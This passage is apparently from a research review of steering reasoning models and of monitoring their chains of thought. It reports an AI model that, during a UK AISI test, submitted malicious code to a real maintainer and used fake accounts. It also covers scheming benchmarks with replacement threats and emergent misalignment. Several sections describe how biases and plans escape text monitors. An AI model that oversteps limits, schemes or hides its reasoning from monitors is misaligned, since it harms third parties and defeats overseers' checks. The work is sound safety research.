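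Long reasoning could explain this, since ablation changes every token and one bad step can spoil a solution. The direction itself could also be the cause, because a vector averaged over reasoning tokens may contain something the model needs to reason. Repeating the tests with the end-of-prompt direction and with a random one would help separate these explanations. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so small losses on it could be due to chance.

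### Where to steer and how strongly

The strengths in different papers are hard to compare because the vectors have different lengths. A more useful number is the size of the push relative to the activation:

$$\rho=\frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its multiplier and $h$ the activation before steering. Kortukov and colleagues used values of roughly 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at every generated token. Even the smallest is half the length of a typical activation, so a gentler push might have broken fewer outputs.

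Steering can also be limited to a few tokens. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to stop a small Qwen3 model from checking its work more than necessary. Vitenko used two auxiliary models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds an activation from the description. At 35 points in a single chain of thought where the Qwen3 model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to read that the model would continue with the solution. The steering direction was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens, with $\rho=1$.

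On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. On the harder MATH-500 set, it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens and lost about 3 points. Steering at a few positions can thus change whole paragraphs, which the model writes without further steering until the next break. The effect reaches those paragraphs through both the new words and the cached activations, and the experiment does not separate the two.

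On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested. A probe predicted whether the next check would correct a wrong answer with an AUC of 0.84, but two attempts to preserve useful checks did not improve the tradeoff between accuracy and length. At full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its runs on hard problems, so counting English words such as "Wait" would miss any checks the model made in Chinese.

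Herrmann and colleagues varied the direction during the reasoning. They added or subtracted directions for working styles, such as planning or verifying, in particular paragraphs. Accuracy on 504 questions rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 points in three models but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two smaller gains could easily be due to chance, but the fall is too large to be. They had tuned the layer and strength on a different set of directions, which may have contributed to the failure.

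These experiments show that selective steering can work, but not that it is better than steering every token. Neither experiment tested a value or a goal. A direction that suppresses checking might also keep a model from reconsidering a harmful plan, so researchers would need to test safety as well as accuracy.

### Letting the model write new reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered whether a model called an external tool. Their steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it later called a tool and when it did not, measured at the last position before the reasoning. They added this direction while the model read the prompt, reasoned and answered. Each test used 100 held-out requests on which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice to the one being steered toward.

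Qwen3-4B can run with its reasoning switched off, so the effect of steering can be compared with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of requests on which steering made the model call a tool when it had originally chosen not to. When2Call and BFCL are the two tool-use benchmarks from the probing experiments.

| Strength | When2Call, with reasoning | When2Call, without | BFCL, with reasoning | BFCL, without |
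|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| 8 | 38% | 18% | 32% | 18% |
| 12 | 62% | 29% | 53% | 27% |

As a control, the researchers added an unrelated true-or-false direction in a setting with activations of similar size, and it changed no choices. Neither random sampling nor a large push in an arbitrary direction can therefore explain the results. Reasoning made almost no difference to the effect of steering at the lowest strength, but roughly doubled it at the highest.

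This seems to conflict with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which steering overturned only 39% of refusals while the original reasoning stayed in place. Esakkiraja and colleagues let the steering change the reasoning too, so the text contained no earlier argument for the opposite choice and could support the new one. The 62% therefore combines the direct effect of steering with the effect of the steered reasoning. How much each contributes is unknown, because the researchers did not insert the steered reasoning into an unsteered run. The direction might also suit runs with reasoning better, since Esakkiraja and colleagues computed it at the point where reasoning begins.

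The result is also weaker evidence for an early decision than it may appear, because the direction came from activations before the reasoning but the steering continued at every later token. Steering only the prompt would test whether the state at the end of the prompt determines the choice.

Two other language models compared each steered response with the original and assigned the change to one of six categories. On When2Call, they chose the same category for 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts or intentions, and the other five as noticing an obstacle and dismissing it. In one example, a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume. The unsteered model replies that it can't play music, but the steered one reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

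Such inventions are likely in this task because many of the requests lack information or have no fitting tool, so the model can hardly call a tool without making something up. When steering discouraged tool calls, 18 of the 27 switches the judges agreed on involved prolonged deliberation and none involved invented facts. The judges also knew the direction of steering. The inventions support the claim that reasoning can justify an imposed choice, but the rate of invention applies only to this task and to steering toward tool calls.

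Longer reasoning is an unreliable sign that steering succeeded. When steering switched Qwen3-4B to calling a tool on When2Call, its average reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens. But its reasoning also grew when steering against tool calls failed to change its decision, from 208 to 477 tokens, which is a larger proportional increase. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the cases that switched had longer reasoning before steering than those that didn't. Steering may work best on requests where the model's decision was already uncertain.

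Stronger steering does not always change more of a model's choices. On the When2Call benchmark, tripling the strength of steering against tool calls in GLM-Z1-9B left the share of changed choices at about 10%.

### Why gpt-oss-20b resists more traits

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied persona vectors to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen of the traits were generic, such as sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy, and the rest described behaviour as a clinician, a primary-school teacher or an agent carrying out tasks. A judge model scored how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. It is intractable if its score starts low and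 barely changes, or if they cannot extract a usable vector for it.

Of the 19 generic traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 7 in gpt-oss-20b, a difference of nine. Four of those nine are explained by gpt-oss-20b having more natural traits (seven, compared with three in Qwen3-8B). A model already expresses its natural traits strongly, so there is little room to increase them, which doesn't show that the model is hard to steer. The other five do reflect real difficulty, because four traits were intractable in gpt-oss-20b and it refused to write the examples needed for a fifth, "evil".

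Of the 17 clinician traits, 10 were steerable, 6 natural and 1 intractable in each model. If written reasoning generally counteracted steering in gpt-oss-20b, we would expect a gap between the models here too. Reasoning also does not protect a model by itself, since Qwen3-4B became easier to steer with reasoning in the tool-calling experiment. Differences in what the two models learned to express or refuse fit these results better. However, steering produced smaller average gains on the clinician traits in gpt-oss-20b (11.6 points) than in Qwen3-4B (18.4 points), so something may weaken steering more generally in gpt-oss-20b.

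The "evil" trait shows how the chain of thought could contribute. Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original model. The average score for evil reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, which suggests that many responses scored near one extreme or the other. When the model still refused, its reasoning often moved towards harmful content and then returned to the safety policy. OpenAI trained this model to recall such policies while reasoning, so the chain of thought may be how that training counteracts the vector.

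That evidence comes from reading examples, and the researchers did not test whether the returning policy sentences caused the refusals. They call the comparison between the models exploratory, since the two also differ in family, size and training. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, which could affect its own scores. A more direct test would be to steer both models with reasoning on and off, then repeat the steered runs with any policy sentences resampled. If gpt-oss-20b became as steerable as Qwen3-8B only when those sentences were absent, the reasoning text would explain the gap. If it remained hard to steer without any reasoning, the gap would have to come from something else that training changed.

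Zeng and colleagues also steered pairs of generic traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 of 171 pairs, both traits were much weaker than when steered alone, and both traits were steerable in all 40. Because they applied both vectors at the maximum strength at the same layer, some of these failures may come from combined steering that was too strong rather than from a conflict between the traits.

### Choosing sentences with a probe

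Kortukov and colleagues also steer without changing any activations. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. The software runs the model on each candidate and records the activations.
3. A probe estimates from these how likely the unwanted or desired behaviour is later on.
4. The software keeps the candidate with the lowest or highest estimate and repeats the process.

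The probe is a small neural network trained to predict the later behaviour. The table shows how often two of the four models displayed a behaviour when the researchers selected against it, did nothing, or selected for it.

| Behaviour | Distilled Llama: against / none / for | gpt-oss-20b: against / none / for |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 29% / 70% / 90% | 3% / 16% / 43% |
| Sycophancy | 14% / 70% / 94% | 43% / 59% / 87% |
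| Choosing survival | 23% / 47% / 78% | 35% / 52% / 63% |
| Choosing wealth | 15% / 43% / 81% | 6% / 8% / 25% |

Every change has the intended sign, as do those for the other behaviours and models. The selected text must carry the whole effect, because the model's activations are always the ones it would compute from that text. Some of the effect may come from the final answer rather than the reasoning, since selection continues through the answer. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the last step could pick a candidate with the desired letter. Stopping selection at the end of the reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes.

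The method keeps text close to what the model would normally write. If the model would write a sentence $s$ with probability $P(s)$, selection from $n$ candidates can produce it with probability at most

$$P_{\text{selected}}(s)\le n\,P(s)$$

Choosing among ten candidates can raise a sentence's frequency from 1% to at most 10%. The effect can still grow large over a long chain because each choice changes the candidates for the next. But if the model almost never writes a sentence that leads to the desired behaviour, the candidates will rarely include one to select with the probe.

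Kortukov and colleagues compared sentence selection with activation steering, which added directions taken from final answers, and allowed only strengths that broke fewer than 10% of outputs. In the distilled Llama, sentence selection was stronger for three behaviours, about equal for one and slightly weaker for two. Activation steering was stronger for three behaviours in gpt-oss-20b and for most behaviours in QwQ-32B, but each model had behaviours that only sentence selection could change without breaking the output.

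Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. In the distilled Llama, activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 settings, while selection raised it in one. Selection uses only sentences the model itself wrote, which nearly guarantees low perplexity, so a low score does not show that the reasoning is still correct. And when the researchers selected for sycophancy in the same model, 15% of responses did not follow the required format.

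Selection also used a probe trained on the reasoning, while activation steering used a direction from the answer. Steering with the direction of a linear probe trained on the reasoning would show whether selection's advantage comes from acting on text or from having a better predictor.

Sentence selection generates about ten times as much text as activation steering and needs a pass through the model to score each candidate. The difference in running time was smaller because the software can write candidates in parallel. On the distilled Llama, sentence selection took 2 to 32 hours per run and activation steering took 2 to 20. Two candidates per step were enough to change behaviour noticeably. Training the probe takes many resampled continuations, but the researchers can reuse the probe afterwards.

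### Editing the reasoning directly

The simplest way to steer a model through its chain of thought is to edit the text as the model writes it. Software can replace a phrase such as "I should refuse", insert a fixed reminder at intervals, or delete an unwanted sentence, and the model then continues from the edited text. This method needs no probe or access to activations, but it requires the ability to edit the reasoning, which users of closed models usually lack.

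A single handwritten sentence may have little effect once the model has a plan, as in the blackmail experiments. Repeating a reminder throughout the reasoning might work better, since the model would read it again after each return to the plan. An insertion at the very start, like the one Hao and colleagues used, may not need to be repeated.

Deleting a phrase and resampling keeps the text natural. But filtering out words like "leverage" removes only one wording of the plan and will miss paraphrases that a probe or a second model might catch. Unlike the on-policy doubts that Macar and colleagues selected, it also gives the model no reason to abandon the plan.

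| Method | Access needed | Extra work during a run | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | Activations | Very little | Loops, broken format, invented justifications |
| Ablating a direction | Activations or weights | Very little | Unfinished runs, lower scores on hard tasks |
| Selecting sentences | Activations and control of the text | Several candidates for each sentence | Little change when all candidates are alike |
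| Editing text | Control of the text | Little for insertions, more for resampling | Return to the earlier plan, or an answer that ignores the edit |

Selecting or editing the reasoning text has an advantage for studying where a disposition is carried, because the activations still result from the visible words. Steering is more useful for testing whether a particular direction matters, provided that the experimenter also tries the resulting text without steering. Edited reasoning is poor evidence about the model's own motives, however, because the experimenter inserted some of the sentences a monitor reads.

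## Monitoring the written reasoning for misaligned goals

The main reason to rely on a chain-of-thought monitor is that a long enough computation has to pass through the text. Suppose an agent is trying to stop its developers from replacing it. It has to work out who makes the decision and what would change that decision, then plan around any oversight. If that takes more steps than one forward pass allows, the model must write some of them down, where a reader can see them.

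The argument for monitoring assumes that a model needs written reasoning to carry out a misaligned plan, and that the text means the same thing to a reader as to the model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how each assumption could fail. The model might reason without putting it into words, or it might encode its reasoning in the text. The text need not be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. The model may also solve harmless tasks without using its written reasoning, provided that tests show it could not cause a catastrophe that way.

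### Whether a plan needs the text

Models differ in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured this with chains of facts in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). A prompt might state that one company operates an airline, that a second company does the first one's ground handling, and that the second company was fined for withholding overtime pay. To connect the airline with the fine, a model has to follow every link. With six links, most of the seven reasoning models could do this only by reasoning in writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not fail without written reasoning until the chain had 15 links. A stronger model may therefore be able to work out a plan in its forward pass when a weaker model would have to write the plan down.

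The researchers then used these chains to test a monitor. The models chose between everyday options, such as two flights, and the prompt contained a fact that counted against the option a model would otherwise pick. When the prompt stated the fact outright, the monitor detected the fact's influence in 12% of the cases where the model switched. When the model had to trace the fact through a chain, the monitor detected that influence in 51%.

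An influence is much easier to see when a model has to reason in writing, but a monitor that knew which fact to look for still missed about half of the switches. This is possibly because the model has to write down the links but not how they affected its decision. For example, it can connect the airline with the fine and then attribute its choice to the departure time.

### Whether the words mean what they seem to mean

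Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, graded reasoning text on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They gave five reasoning models hard problems from sources such as the AIME competition and kept only the correct solutions, because a correct solution shows that the model did the necessary reasoning somewhere. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the five models, so the researchers checked for bias towards its own text by repeating the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got similar scores. Average legibility was between 97% and almost 100%, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. Scores fell sharply when the researchers encoded the text or removed steps from it, which shows that the grader can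 detect blatant faults.

High legibility alone would not rule out a private code like the shifted numbers that Levy and colleagues describe. High coverage is better evidence against one, because if the text leads a reader to the right answer when taken at face value, the model probably used the words in their ordinary sense. But this works only where a right answer exists. A fluent and complete argument for hiring either of two candidates would score well on both scales, whatever had actually determined the model's choice. Emmons and colleagues also stress that they measured how models write by default, which may differ from how models write when trying to evade a monitor.

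### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents work by Guan and colleagues, tests the monitor's predictions directly. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint. The result depends on both parties, since a more capable monitor or plainer reasoning can raise it. The suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments, which fall into three types:

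- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solution routes, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
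- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that the researchers can check independently, such as whether a program games its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the intervention evaluations, which leave a monitor without the reasoning little evidence, because an answer of "B" looks the same whether or not a hint produced it. The comparison is fairer for outcome properties, because the actions could reveal the misbehaviour.

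Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. The researchers trained each model size only once, and one medium-sized model clearly departed from the trend. They also asked a model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy". The monitor was helped more by reading the model's new reasoning in response to this question than by reading the answer alone. Hao and colleagues found a similar difference when models left an inserted reason out of their explanations.

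The suite's overall score is a product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that is right 87% of the time on both kinds of case scores about 0.76, while one that flags cases at random averages at most 0.25. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the average across OpenAI's suite at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Scruples, a test of sycophancy, had very low monitorability. Sycophancy resembles a value more than a plan, because a model can lean towards the user's opinion without working anything out first.

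### How poorly models control their reasoning text

A model that knows about a monitor might try to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 reasoning models could do something similar on request. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The share of chains that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%.

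Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning lowered scores, and reinforcement learning cut one OLMo model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models about the monitoring raised scores slightly.

The scoring may explain part of this. If one capital letter counts as failure, a model that gets 99.9% of its words right will comply throughout a 2,000-word chain only about 14% of the time. A model could therefore score low even if it controls any one sentence well, and longer chains would lower its score even if its control stayed the same. The strict standard is reasonable for hiding a plan, since one slip may alert a monitor. OpenAI warns that following a style instruction is only a proxy for concealing one's own goal, and that training that acts directly on the reasoning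 text could still make it harder to monitor. A model also needs no control to leave out an influence that it would never have written down.

### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

In their main experiment, Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared two ways of introducing the same irrelevant detail. In the explicit version, the prompt instructed the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the implicit version, the prompt only included the detail, either as a passing remark or, in the multiple-choice task, by always putting the correct answers to the example questions in the same position. The table shows how often the monitor detected the detail's influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour. The last column shows the results with an added system prompt of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias.

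| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% across six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of a coding library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models told to hide an influence were about as easy to catch, or easier, because they tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning, whereas a passing remark gives them no such instruction to discuss. The results for the debiasing prompts are more worrying for developers. In the everyday choices, one of these prompts told models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing. The models switched almost as often as before but mentioned the reason less. A developer reading this reasoning might conclude that the bias was gone.

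On the everyday choices, the monitor's g-mean² was 0.16, the same as its detection rate, which suggests that it raised hardly any false alarms. A monitor that flagged more readily might catch more, but in deployment a monitor would not know which detail to look for. For the Claude models, the tested monitor had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions, although detection on this task was no higher than 40% for any model. Duzan and Cooper Stickland suggest that monitors with access to activations might catch some of what text-only monitors miss, as probes sometimes did for refusal.

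### Scheming in the reasoning, in the actions or in both

An agent's hidden goal can show in its reasoning or in its actions. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, examined the two separately in 400 scenarios that give an agent tools and a harmless short-term task. Some versions add a long-term goal, such as making itself hard to replace, and some add a threat of replacement or a hint about how to pursue the goal. A judge model counted a run as scheming only if it found signs of both a misaligned goal and covert behaviour. The researchers then sorted the scheming runs by whether the evidence appeared in the reasoning only, in the actions only, or in both.

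Reasoning-only scheming was most common when the prompt threatened replacement but supplied no goal or hint. It was least common with detailed hints, at 0.3% and 0.5% for two Qwen models and between 13% and 20% for o4-mini, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A monitor reading these chains could warn before any harm occurred, though it would also flag some agents that were not going to act. Ruan and colleagues report nontrivial rates of action-only scheming in every version. In these cases, agents made suspicious tool calls or file edits while their reasoning omitted the purpose or presented the step as routine.

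These counts are uncertain because the judge must have labelled every run as scheming when it was tested against human labels, including the 17% that people considered innocent. Its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and its recall was 100%, which is possible only if it never correctly labelled a run as innocent. Some of the action-only cases may therefore be ordinary edits. The reasoning also includes a scratchpad that the prompt asked for, which a model may treat as part of its reply.

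Most of the scheming depended on a goal that the experimenters supplied. Adding such a goal raised the scheming rate from 22–32% to 74–81%. Even the lower figures are probably too high for agents in general, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed. In 50 scenarios not selected this way, Qwen3-32B never schemed unless the prompt added a goal, a threat or a hint. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how agents pursue assigned goals than of any values of their own.

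### How a value can shape the text without appearing in it

Unlike a plan, a value can slightly influence many separate choices, such as which objection to pursue or when to stop checking. The model can make each of these choices in a single forward pass, so the argument from necessity does not imply that it must write the value down.

A simple calculation shows how little a reader may see. Suppose that at 41 points in a chain the model mentions either a consideration for option A or one for option B, and that it finally chooses the option with more in its favour. A neutral model mentions each kind half the time. If a slight preference raises the chance of mentioning A to 55% at every point, the model chooses A in about 74% of chains instead of 50%. A typical chain from this model has 23 considerations for A and 18 for B. The evidence of bias in that chain is the likelihood ratio

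$$\frac{0.55^{23}\times 0.45^{18}}{0.5^{41}}\approx 1.3$$

A reader who started with even odds that the model was biased should end with odds of only 1.3 to 1, even though the bias strongly affects the outcome. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take a little over 20 chains on average, and the reader would have to know how a neutral model writes.

Researchers can test whether something in the prompt influenced a model's answer by removing it, as Macar and colleagues did when they traced the gradual effect of unmentioned hints. A value in the weights is harder to remove. Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite work by Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models' own values covertly bias their answers in practice. The bias appeared in tasks such as giving advice and grading, without any added cue.

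### The attack during a UK government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

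The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. At a point just before the model submitted the code, they took the summary it would continue from and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

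After about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs, even with 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. The model thus responded to a command in the text but hardly at all to the facts, even though it drew the right conclusion from them when asked. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. This gap between what models say and do depends partly on the question asked, because only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models clearly attacked while stating that the maintainer was real.

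The question and answer were in a separate branch, so the model's judgement of harm was never in the text it acted on. Inserting that answer into the attacking run would test whether it changes the model's behavior. In a related test, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model more often called the maintainer simulated, although the evidence did not support this. This would fit a feedback loop in which attacking makes the model more likely to believe the maintainer is simulated, and that belief then supports the attack, but the researchers did not examine activations.

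They could read the full reasoning, which plainly showed the attack, including how to disguise the malicious code. It also contained evidence against the model's excuse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model concluded that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The reasoning was also informative when models held back. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

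Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replicated incident contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a drive to complete the task led to the attack, but they infer this from the pattern of the model's mistakes. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the attack continue. Less capable Claude models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The count comes from answers to questions, although a preliminary look at the reasoning found similar errors. The maintainer was real, so the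 researchers may also have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion.

A monitor that accepts such arguments will classify the behaviour as an attack on a simulated target, which the exercise allows. After a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model had justified it with invalid reasoning. In the AISI case, the model wrote out its plan in ordinary words, so both premises of the argument for monitoring held. A monitor would still have had to check the model's claims against the rules of the exercise and the identity of the target.

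## How training changes what the reasoning text reveals

Mythos 5 planned its attack in ordinary words, but further training could change how a model writes about such plans. Reasoning text in the training data can alter the weights so that a model behaves differently even when it writes no reasoning. Training can also reward or penalize what the reasoning text says, and the model may then stop mentioning something it still does. Anyone who relies on a monitor or an activation direction has to check for both effects.

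### Reasoning in the training data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Not Just the Destination, But the Journey*, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful answers constant and varied the reasoning before them to test whether the reasoning adds to the answers' effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made a simpler comparison in *Conditional misalignment*, either keeping the reasoning or deleting it.

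The training examples were trivia questions with confident wrong answers. During training, a system prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly on purpose, as if playing a game. This technique, called inoculation prompting, gives bad behaviour an innocent explanation so that the model does not adopt it more widely. It often works if the prompt is absent after training, but restoring the prompt can trigger malicious answers to questions unrelated to trivia.

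The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on about 6,000 of Qwen3-32B's answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models general questions, using the training-time prompt with reasoning mode off.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| The same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

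Of the 15-point fall, 12 points come between the first two rows, where neither training set contains reasoning text. Qwen3-32B may have written different answers after reasoning. The second set also kept the empty markers where the reasoning had been, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this format alone may have some effect.

Only a comparison of the last two rows isolates the effect of the reasoning text, which halved the rate. The researchers think the text works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it includes a statement in each example that the user wants a wrong answer. But the same paper shows that misalignment often appears only when a test resembles the training data. The model in the last row was trained to give wrong answers after reasoning but tested without reasoning, so 3.1% may be too low. Repeating the test with reasoning switched on would check this. The effect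 was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B.

Whichever explanation is right, the last two models differ in their weights, since neither wrote any reasoning during the test, and a monitor would have had nothing to read. The reasoning made the model safer in this experiment, probably because it gave an innocent explanation. Reasoning that endorsed the harm might make a model less safe.

### A persona in the words and in the activations

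*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which a disposition from training appeared both in reasoning text and in activations, though in different models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. The models became misaligned on unrelated questions too. A reward is a single number, which conveys much less than a full example answer, so the researchers suspect that training strengthened a representation of bad characters that the model already had.

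The original o3-mini's reasoning often included a reminder that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training on wrong answers, the models' reasoning sometimes named another character instead, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This happened on substantially more prompts than it did with models rewarded for correct advice.

To study activations, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a chat model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then steered with each. A feature they call the "toxic persona" controlled misalignment best. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature could also distinguish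 misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before their answers showed any misalignment.

The persona in o3-mini's text may be the toxic feature put into words, but nobody tested this, because the text came from one model and the feature from the other. A test would require finding the feature in o3-mini, checking whether it rises before the model names the persona, and then deleting the name and resampling. If misaligned answers remained as common without the name, the name would be a symptom, like the declarations of self-preservation in the blackmail scenario. The researchers had also deliberately trained in the misalignment that the monitor and the feature detected, and they describe no penalty on the models for writing about it.

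Further training can also make either detector show less misalignment than remains in the model. Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similarly misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 harmless examples and also got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was only about 0.4%, but it was zero for the unmodified model. A direction measured only on ordinary prompts could miss the remaining disposition, as the usual questions did.

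### When the activations shift and the answers do not

Training can also change a reasoning model's activations while leaving its reasoning and answers apparently unaffected. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, increasing the share of subtly harmful advice in steps from none to all. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason first. Kaplan tested whether the models sought more resources or autonomy than a task needed, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. Kaplan also measured their activations along directions for particular traits, an approach similar to persona vectors.

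In Llama, the activations and behaviour shifted together as the share of harmful advice grew. In Qwen with reasoning on, the activations shifted steadily but the answers did not. With three-quarters harmful advice, Qwen still behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, and its behaviour changed clearly only at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, in line with its activations.

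A monitor reading the chain of thought would not have caught this misalignment, because the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers that followed it. Its reading would still have been accurate for how the model behaved when it reasoned. The activation direction correctly predicted how the model would behave without reasoning, but overstated the danger when the model reasoned. An operator who shortens the reasoning to save money moves the model towards the no-reasoning setting.

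Filling the reasoning section with meaningless text hid roughly half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, although Kaplan considers this estimate less certain. Part of the effect must therefore come from the format. If the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, any reasoning section would make the test look less like the training data. Conditional misalignment stays hidden in the same way. Real reasoning might also have worked by recalling reasons to behave well, as gpt-oss-20b recalls safety policies.

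Larger models may not get the same protection. According to Kaplan's summary of earlier work, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice with reasoning off and still got misaligned answers when reasoning was on. The reasoning before those answers often read as a harmless justification, and a monitor missed the misalignment. By contrast, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and found that in 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer was not. How much the reasoning text reveals after harmful training therefore varies widely, and testing a model with reasoning both on and off is an easy way to find some of the hidden cases.

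### Penalties that remove the words

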